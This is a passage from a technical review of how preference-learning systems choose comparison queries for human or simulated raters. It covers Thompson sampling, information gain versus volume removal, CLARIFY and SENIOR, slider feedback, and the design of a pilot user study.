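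A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro answered all of these queries in place of human raters. It predicted about 75% of people's choices in a set of held-out comparisons. Its answers were also noisy. When a query was repeated, the two answers matched only 62% of the time on average, as they would for a rater who chose one of the responses about 75% of the time.

### Queries for users and queries for paid raters

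In later work, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the language model on each new batch of answers so that it wrote better candidates for the next batch. They also tested a fixed language model, like the one in the earlier study. This version stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed model couldn't supply better responses.

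They distinguish two situations. An app that asks its users to compare responses has to keep both responses good, because the users want help with something. A company that pays raters can show them a poor response if their answer will be useful. For this second case, the system chooses the first response $y$ by Thompson sampling, and the second as

$$y' = \arg\max_b \operatorname{Var}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,b)\big)\right],$$

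where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the variance is over the ensemble, and $b$ ranges over the candidates. If every network gives two paraphrases an even chance, the variance is zero. If half the networks give $y$ a 20% chance of winning and half give it 80%, the variance is 0.09, so the system would choose that pair over the paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on summarising online posts, with a reward model as the rater. Two Thompson picks gave the best responses during learning, but the final language model improved faster with one Thompson pick and one uncertain response. Even choosing the most uncertain pair worked better for the final model than two Thompson picks. Liu and colleagues explain that two responses of similarly high quality reveal less and produce smaller updates when the system trains the language model on them.

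Asghari and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind the 2024 study, also moved away from double Thompson sampling. Their system draws 16 responses from the current language model and shows the pair on which 100 reward networks disagree most. This is essentially the infomax rule that had lost in the 2024 study. It may work better now because the responses come from a model that keeps improving, so even the pair with the most disagreement is likely to contain reasonable ones. This explanation is a guess, since the team didn't compare the rule with double Thompson sampling.

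Their system needed fewer than 20,000 simulated answers to match a conventional one that had used 200,000. Choosing pairs well accounts for only part of this gain, because the conventional system collected all its comparisons from the initial language model. A version that updated the model continuously but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional one. Their projected 1,000-fold reduction in answers needed, at a million answers, relies on extrapolating the conventional system's performance to a billion answers, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

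### Why two strong responses can make a poor comparison

Two excellent responses, like two clean drives, can be very hard to rank. If raters prefer one response 57.5% of the time, it takes about 170 independent votes to bring the margin of error below the lead. If they prefer it 75% of the time, about a dozen are enough. A reward model can learn from many prompts at once, so it doesn't need that many votes on each pair, but each vote on a close pair still gives less information about which response is better.

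*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and each selection method chose a pair of responses. A large language model then scored both from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response became the preferred one. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model.

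The table shows the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the gains over the untrained starting model on tests scored from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Preferred | Rejected | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
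| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, but the resulting training data were worse than random pairs for both models. Choosing the most uncertain pair yielded mediocre responses, mostly from small, older models whose quality was hard to predict. Two of the methods are new. Reversed double Thompson sampling picks the best response under one sampled reward function and the worst under another. The other picks the pair with the largest quality gap that is plausible under the ensemble.

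One of the four language model tests, which compares chat responses, has much larger gains than the others and so has the most influence on the average. Without it, the average gain is 0.019 for double Thompson sampling, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.083 for the reversed method, which leaves the order unchanged. The training algorithm matters more, since double Thompson sampling and random pairs both did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though they needed large datasets.

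These results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 study. In that study, the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model, so it was useful to learn to distinguish between the strongest candidates. Melikidze and colleagues' reward model had to judge a wider variety of responses, and their language model learned directly from the contrast in each pair.

Contrast alone improved a language model substantially in this test. The largest language model gain, 0.137, came from always pairing a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and assuming that the larger model's response was better. This method uses no rater, so it can't capture what any particular rater wants. A reward model trained on those pairs gained only 0.100, far less than one trained on random pairs.

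Other methods also build contrast into the pair. *PILAF* (2025) draws one response from an optimistic version of the current policy $\pi$ and one from a conservative version:

$$\pi^+(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^-(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)}.$$

If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's is about 2.7 times higher under the optimistic version than under $\pi$, and about 2.7 times lower under the conservative one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varies the contrast between paired responses. It takes responses at seven points in each prompt's reward distribution, from the lowest to the highest, and trains a separate language model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

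*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found that careful selection had little or no benefit over random sampling when small modern language models were trained on their own responses with DPO. It attributes this to the variety of those responses and to how much the models had already learned in pretraining. It tested only one active method, which selected uncertain prompts and then filtered the pairs by the difference in predicted reward.

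None of these language-model studies had people answer the selected queries. In the robot studies *DAPPER* and *CLARIFY*, people found similar pairs harder to judge, which suggests that they would also find it harder to choose between two strong responses. But results from the automated judges can't confirm this. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scores each response separately, so it never compares two long and almost equally good answers. It also agreed with people on only 62.7% of a set of human comparisons.

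### What the candidate pool leaves out

Best-of-many selection can only choose from the responses the language model writes. If each response has a 1% chance of being excellent, 100 responses will include an excellent one 63% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will include one less than 10% of the time. If none of the responses is excellent, a better reward model won't help find one.

A pool of only good responses can also hurt performance. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted their pool to the 15 largest language models, performance with the reversed method fell substantially. Using the 15 smallest reduced performance less, probably because their responses still varied in quality. A pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30 and required generating only a third as many responses.

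The system can add variety by using different language models or, as Liu and colleagues do, by updating the model during learning. It should also filter out pairs of paraphrases, especially for short factual questions, where many candidates may give the same answer.

### Starting from old preferences

Developers often already have a large set of comparisons, but these may be biased or come from raters who didn't fully understand the task. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) combines existing comparisons with new queries. It builds on *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), which used old preferences in the same way for simpler problems with no sequence of states.

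Their model of the rater separates two kinds of error. Let $\theta$ be the true reward weights and $\vartheta$ the rater's own idea of them. The rater prefers $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot (\Phi(\tau_0) - \Phi(\tau_1))\big), \qquad \vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta, I/\lambda^2).$$

A low $\beta$ means the rater answers carelessly, and a low $\lambda$ means the rater has the wrong idea of the task. Careless mistakes tend to average out over many answers, but a rater with the wrong idea will repeat the same mistake.

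The old comparisons determine the system's prior. Each round then works much like dueling posterior sampling, except that the aim is to end with a good policy, regardless of the quality of the trajectories along the way.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected shortfall shrinks with more new queries, more old comparisons and a more competent rater. They say that the result is worse when the old trajectories cover the states poorly, but their bound has no explicit term for which states those trajectories visited. Such a term would help a designer with a skewed dataset estimate how much worse the result would be.

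Exact sampling from this belief is impractical, but refitting the reward function to random subsets of the data approximates it. Each refit keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and randomly shifts the prior. The resulting reward function serves as one sample, like a network in an ensemble.

In simulations of RiverSwim and the car in the valley, this method had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling, which also started from the old data, and another method that started without it. The main comparison used 1,000 old answers from a highly competent simulated rater, which favours a method designed to exploit them. The method also requires known or estimated values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

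Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the method on image generation, using a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences between pairs of images. Here a trajectory is the series of steps that turns random noise into a picture. The final images had higher estimated rewards than those from dueling posterior sampling. They suggest that the method could suit long conversations with a language model, where a user may only know after several exchanges whether the model has helped. Their main experiments don't include text.

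## Measuring what a query costs the rater

Most experiments on learning from comparisons measure the rater's effort by counting queries, so an obvious choice between two short clips counts the same as a confusing choice between two long ones. This is reasonable when a program answers the queries. But sampling reward functions is meant partly to spare people from judging nonsensical trajectories, and only measurements on people can show whether it does.

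### Five burdens

A query can burden the rater in at least five ways, which call for different measurements.

| Burden | Sign in the rater's answers | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strange behaviour | "Can't tell" | Whether each clip looks like an attempt at the task |
| Near-identical options | "About equal" | Whether the rater can see any difference |
| Options that differ in too many ways | Slow answers that change on a repeat | Reported difficulty, for pairs the rater can tell apart |
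| Long clips | Fewer answers per hour | Playing time and number of replays |
| Waiting for the system | Complaints, or giving up | Seconds from one answer to the next query |

A skip rate is hard to interpret if raters use the same button to skip strange clips and identical ones, so the interface needs a separate button for each. Timing should start when the clips finish playing, or long clips will look like hard decisions. Raters can also answer quickly because they are careless, so their answers should be checked for consistency too.

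Researchers can check a rater's consistency by repeating some queries later with left and right swapped. If a rater picks the same option with probability $p$ each time, the two answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 82% implies a $p$ of 90%, and agreement of 50% implies that the rater is guessing. Raters may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

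The time raters spend waiting for queries is the easiest burden to measure, and it can be the largest. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), 15 people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One system learned from five demonstrations, and another from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The second system took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes in all, and several participants complained. Participants preferred the robot trained by the second system, but they didn't rate that system as easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the arm during the demonstrations.

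*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reduces the waiting by generating several queries at once, so the system resamples reward functions once per batch instead of after every answer. But no query in a batch can build on the answers to the others, so the system has to make the queries differ from each other, and larger batches tend to need more answers in total.

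The rater's total time divided by the number of clear answers combines several of these burdens in one measure. Suppose a rater waits 45 seconds for a system to compute each query, takes 15 seconds to watch and answer it, and gives a clear answer to 90% of queries. Each clear answer then takes about 67 seconds. If another system computes queries in 2 seconds but only 60% get a clear answer, each clear answer takes about 28 seconds. The second system takes less of the rater's time even though its queries are more confusing, but the answers it collects may be less accurate or less informative.

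### Volume removal and information gain

Some rules for choosing queries make the rater's job harder. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used one such rule, called volume removal, to learn reward functions in 2017. After each answer, the system updates the probabilities of the sampled reward functions. Before it rescales them, the new probabilities add up to less than one, and the missing amount is the volume removed.

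Let $\bar P(q)$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the samples. This answer would remove a volume of $1 - \bar P(q)$, so the expected volume removed by a query $Q$ is

$$\text{VR}(Q) = \sum_q \bar P(q)\,[1 - \bar P(q)] = 1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2.$$

With two options, the highest possible score is 0.5, reached when each answer has an average probability of 50%. Two identical options always reach it, because every sampled reward function predicts a 50% chance for each option. Either answer then halves the probability of every reward function, and rescaling restores the original belief. The query removes as much volume as any query can, but the system learns nothing from it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of options.

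Information gain, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proposed for these queries in 2019, subtracts the rater's own uncertainty. With $M$ sampled reward functions, it is

$$\text{IG}(Q) = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{w} H\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty of a rater who has one of the sampled reward functions in mind. The score is high when the system can't predict the answer but the rater could give it confidently.

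The next table compares the two scores for four invented queries. Half of the sampled reward functions make one prediction and half make another.

| Query | First option wins, half the samples | First option wins, other half | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clear disagreement | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Partial disagreement | 95% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
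| Foregone conclusion | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the identical options the same score as the clear disagreement and a higher score than the partial disagreement, even though the system would learn something from the latter. Information gain gives the identical options a score of zero. Both scores take a similar amount of computation.

The two options in a real query are rarely identical, but nearly identical options cause the same trouble. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the rater prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split that range in half, but no passenger could tell the difference.

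They also tested the two rules with people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each query. After every query, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

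The participants found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain.

The participants had to choose one of the two options, which put volume removal at a disadvantage. If the rater can also answer "about equal", identical options no longer get the highest volume removal score. In simulations, adding this answer greatly improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

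### An answerable query can still be strange

The system offered a choice between repeated crashes and reversing off the road because it selected queries by information gain, which depends only on the predicted answers. It also picked those queries from 500,000 randomly generated ones. The user study couldn't detect this problem because participants were asked how easy the choice was, not whether either trajectory was sensible.

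Information gain can also underestimate the work of comparing options that differ in many ways. It treats a choice as easy if the total difference in reward is large, but a person has to weigh every difference to reach that total. Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a cost from the information gain. Their example of a cost is

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{i}| + \max_{j \neq i} |\Psi_j|,$$

where $\Psi$ lists the differences in each feature, $i$ is the feature with the largest difference, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. If a pair of drives differs by 2 on smoothness and 0.1 on speed, the cost is $\epsilon - 1.9$. If it differs by 2 on both, the cost is $\epsilon$. This favours pairs in which one difference stands out, provided that the features have comparable scales. They tested it only with simulated users, so whether people find such pairs easier remains open.

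Subtracting a cost also gives a stopping rule. They prove that the system should stop when even the best query costs more than the information it is expected to provide. The cost could include measured time, but the designer would have to decide how many bits a second of the rater's time is worth. At 0.01 bits per second, a 45-second query costs 0.45 bits. The clear disagreement in the table would still be worth asking about, but the partial one would not.

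### Why predictions near one half select hard pairs

A common shortcut is to choose pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%. With a single reward network, these are the pairs the network predicts will be hardest to compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a prediction of 52% means that the two total rewards differ by only 0.08, so a rater with those preferences would be close to guessing. Early in training, the network may be wrong and the pair may be easy. As its predictions improve, more of the selected pairs will be real near-ties.

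Averaging several networks' predictions doesn't solve this, because the average is 50% for both the identical options and the clear disagreement in the table. The system has to measure how much the individual predictions differ, as information gain and DUO's interval do.

Even choosing pairs by disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can produce pairs that are hard to compare. In tests of *CLARIFY*, a simulated rater skipped any pair whose returns were too close. It gave a clear answer to 32% of the queries chosen by disagreement on a dial-turning task and 13% on a hammering task, the lowest shares of the four methods compared. This is probably because networks disagree most easily about which segment is better when the two are nearly equal.

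A hard query can still be useful. On the four-legged walking task in the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by the entropy of a single network's prediction also beat random choice. But their simulated rater could judge a pair to be tied without effort.

### Selecting pairs that people can tell apart

*CLARIFY* uses the rater's earlier answers to learn which pairs of segments are easy to tell apart. It trains a network to represent each segment as a point, so that segments the rater has told apart are far from each other and segments the rater couldn't distinguish are close together. *CLARIFY* then favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and picks the ones on which the reward networks disagree most.

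The researchers tested this by answering queries themselves, using 1.5-second clips. They answered 100 queries in each of three runs per method on a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk.

| Result | *CLARIFY* | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the final policy | 421 | 266 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 55 correct answers per 100 queries for *CLARIFY* and 36 for ensemble disagreement. More of the difference between them comes from accuracy than from clarity. The clarity gap is also less certain, because the share of clear answers had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points across runs.

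Ordinary raters might have found the task harder than the researchers did, because the researchers already knew what the robot was supposed to do and followed a fixed list of criteria. They first chose the robot that stood more stably, then broke ties by speed or smoothness, and finally by posture. Such a list makes it much easier to compare robots that differ in several ways, since the rater doesn't have to weigh one difference against another.

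Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear made learning worse. The success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial-turning task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on a sweeping task. The researchers suspect that these queries were too similar. A system that minimises the effort of each query can therefore waste the rater's effort on many easy, nearly identical queries.

*SENIOR* selects for visible movement instead. It first measures how spread out the robot hand's positions are in each segment and keeps the pairs with the most movement. From those, it selects pairs in which the hands move in different directions. One arm reaching left and another reaching up should be easier to compare than two arms that barely move.

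That is a sensible guess about what people find easy, but a program, not a person, labelled the queries using the true reward, and the tests on a real robot only evaluated the finished policies. One version of the full method reached an average success rate of 97% on six simulated tasks, compared with at most 70% for the methods it was tested against. Part of this came from a separate change to how the robot explores. The results show that the method as a whole learns well from simulated answers, but they don't measure the burden on human raters.

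The measure of direction can give two hands moving in the same direction the score for opposite directions. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a hand moved most but not which way the hand moved along it. Using the displacement from the start of the segment to its end would avoid this error for simple movements.

### Letting raters say more

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to get more information from each answer. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and in his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation.

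In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let the rater move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory. The slider runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 0 for no preference. The study compared the slider with soft choice, in which the rater picks either trajectory or "about equal". The task was to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink, including which drink to bring and whether to carry it over a pan.

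Two online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, compared the two kinds of answer. One used random queries, and the other used queries chosen by information gain. Each participant answered ten queries per method. In both studies, the reward functions learned from the slider predicted the participant's answers to ten new queries significantly better.

Participants nevertheless rated soft choice as slightly but consistently easier than the slider. They didn't find the slider significantly more expressive, and they were about equally satisfied with the behaviour learned from each. Wilde and colleagues conclude that the better learning outweighs the small loss of ease, but that depends on how much longer a slider answer takes, which they didn't measure. The slider would save a lot of work if each answer took 10% longer but only half as many queries were needed, though it might not if raters agonise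 over the difference between 0.6 and 0.7.

### What simulated raters leave out

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because testing every algorithm with people would take too long. Their program first skips the query if both segments are too poor, then records a tie if their total rewards are close enough. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry model and reverses it with a set probability, which is 10% for the simulated rater that makes mistakes.

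The program can also imitate a short-sighted rater, who mostly judges the end of the clip. It multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that remains after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight. The benchmark tests these departures from perfect answers one at a time, though a designer can combine them.

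Agents generally did well with raters who skipped queries or called ties, but often did badly with raters who gave wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, a rater who called ties produced better agents than one who always chose the better segment. Results like these help find algorithms that fail when answers are unreliable.

Experiments that use a program in place of a human rater can't show which queries make people unreliable. The program is as likely to reverse an obvious answer as a close one, and its error rate doesn't rise when the behaviour is confusing or after many queries. One of the B-Pref experiments used 2,000 queries, and a person who took ten seconds on each would need more than five and a half hours.

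A designer could make the simulated rater more realistic by fitting its rates of ties and mistakes to people's answers at different levels of similarity between clips, and by adding a separate error rate for clips that raters described as strange. The simulated rater could then help predict how a new query rule would perform, but only for kinds of behaviour that people had already judged.

### A pilot test

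None of the user studies above compares early rollouts, queries optimised for information gain and solved trajectories under the same conditions. A small team could run this comparison on a task with a few known features, such as the simulated car.

1. Give every rater 20 queries from each of the three sources, in random order. Keep a separate belief for each source, updated only from the answers to that source's queries.
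2. Use clips of the same length, and the same starting state within each pair. Hide the source from both the rater and the person running the session.
3. Compute each source's next query while the rater is answering queries from the others. Show every query after the same short pause, so that the delay doesn't reveal the source, and log the real computing time.
4. Provide four answers: the first clip, the second clip, "about equal" and "can't tell". Then ask how easy the choice was, from 1 to 7, and whether each clip looked like an attempt at the task.
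5. Repeat four queries from each source later in the session, with left and right swapped.
6. Finish with 20 test comparisons that are the same for everyone, drawn from a mixture of the three sources. Use them to check how well each learned reward function predicts the rater's choices.

Each rater answers 92 queries, which would take about 38 minutes at 25 seconds per query, including the ratings. The team should record answer time, replays, how often raters give each answer, ease ratings, the verdicts on each clip, agreement on repeated queries, computing time, and accuracy on the test comparisons. That accuracy shows whether the system learned less from an easier set of queries.

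The main outcome could be the ease rating, averaged for each rater and source. Solved trajectories would then have two comparisons, one with early rollouts and one with information gain. Both should allow for a difference in either direction, because information gain could well produce the easier queries. The number of raters needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

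where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between raters. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference.

Suppose a difference of one point on the seven-point scale matters and $\sigma$ is 1.5 points. Splitting a 5% risk of a false alarm equally between the two comparisons gives $z_\alpha = 2.24$, and an 80% chance of detecting each difference gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. The formula then gives 22 raters, which a small-sample correction raises to 24. If one rater in ten might drop out, the team should recruit 27.

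The number of raters needed depends heavily on these assumptions. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 90 raters, while 15 would be enough only if the difference were about 1.3 points. The calculation counts raters instead of ratings because one person's ratings tend to be similar, so 20 ratings from each of 24 people are not 480 independent measurements.

The test would be less precise for some of the other outcomes. 24 raters would give 96 repeated queries per source, so an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if all the repeats were independent. $\sigma$ is a guess until people have used the interface. The team can estimate it from the first eight or so raters, with the names of the sources still hidden, and then decide how many more to recruit.
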